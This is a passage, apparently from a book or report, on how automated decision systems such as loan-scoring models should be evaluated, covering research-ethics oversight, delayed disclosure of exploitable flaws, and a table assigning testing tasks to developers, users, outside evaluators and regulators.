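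The protection people get may depend on who runs the test. In *Human Subjects Research*, Waters notes that formal oversight is often compulsory in healthcare, education and federally funded research, and recommends the same methods elsewhere. A university might need a committee's approval to vary what loan applicants see, while a lender could make the same change as a product update without that approval. Rules based on the risk to the applicant would remove this incentive to keep testing in-house.

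### When a published fault helps people exploit it

If an evaluator reports that a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants who make more phone calls, applicants can use that finding to raise their scores. The methods used in an audit can also be hard to distinguish from fraud. A researcher might audit a lender by sending it applications from 30 invented people, which resembles what the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did to prepare a theft.

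Computer-security researchers face the same problem, and usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period. This suits a fault such as the database queries in Allegheny, which the county could repair. It suits an easily faked input less well, because the lender may have nothing to replace it with. Delaying publication indefinitely would then protect the lender from criticism and leave honest applicants at a disadvantage to those who had already learned how to fake the input.

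The risk of gaming also depends on what the evaluator publishes. Applicants could do a great deal with the exact weights a lender's model gives to easily changed inputs, but almost nothing with its error rate for women or the share of overrides that proved right. An evaluator could publish the error rates and override results immediately and show the weights to a regulator, or to another evaluator who can confirm that the secrecy is justified. METR's right to say publicly whether it agrees with Anthropic's redactions is a useful model for this.

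### Dividing the work

The right tester depends on the task, and most tasks need a second party to supply something or to check the result.

| Task | Best placed to do it | What others should contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Try a prototype on people over several sessions | Developer | An outsider holds the pass mark, set in advance |
| Compare live inputs with source records | Organisation using the system | The developer lists every input and its expected values |
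| Record overrides, reasons and outcomes | Organisation using the system | An outside evaluator does the analysis |
| Run a randomised trial | Outside evaluator, with the organisation | An ethics committee approves the plan and the stopping rule |
| Observe daily work and interview staff | Outside evaluator | Managers agree not to see who said what |
| Find failures that nobody anticipated | Users, affected people and paid searchers | The developer measures how common each failure is |
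| Measure how easily people can game the inputs | Outside evaluator | The developer changes the rule before details come out |
| Compel access and set minimum tests | Regulator | Evaluators report when a company obstructs them |

A small county or lender can't afford all of this, but it can check its inputs and record overrides, which mostly takes discipline. It can also split the cost of a trial with others that use the same product. A regulator could go further by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. That would provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer, and it would stop companies from avoiding a critical evaluator by hiring another.
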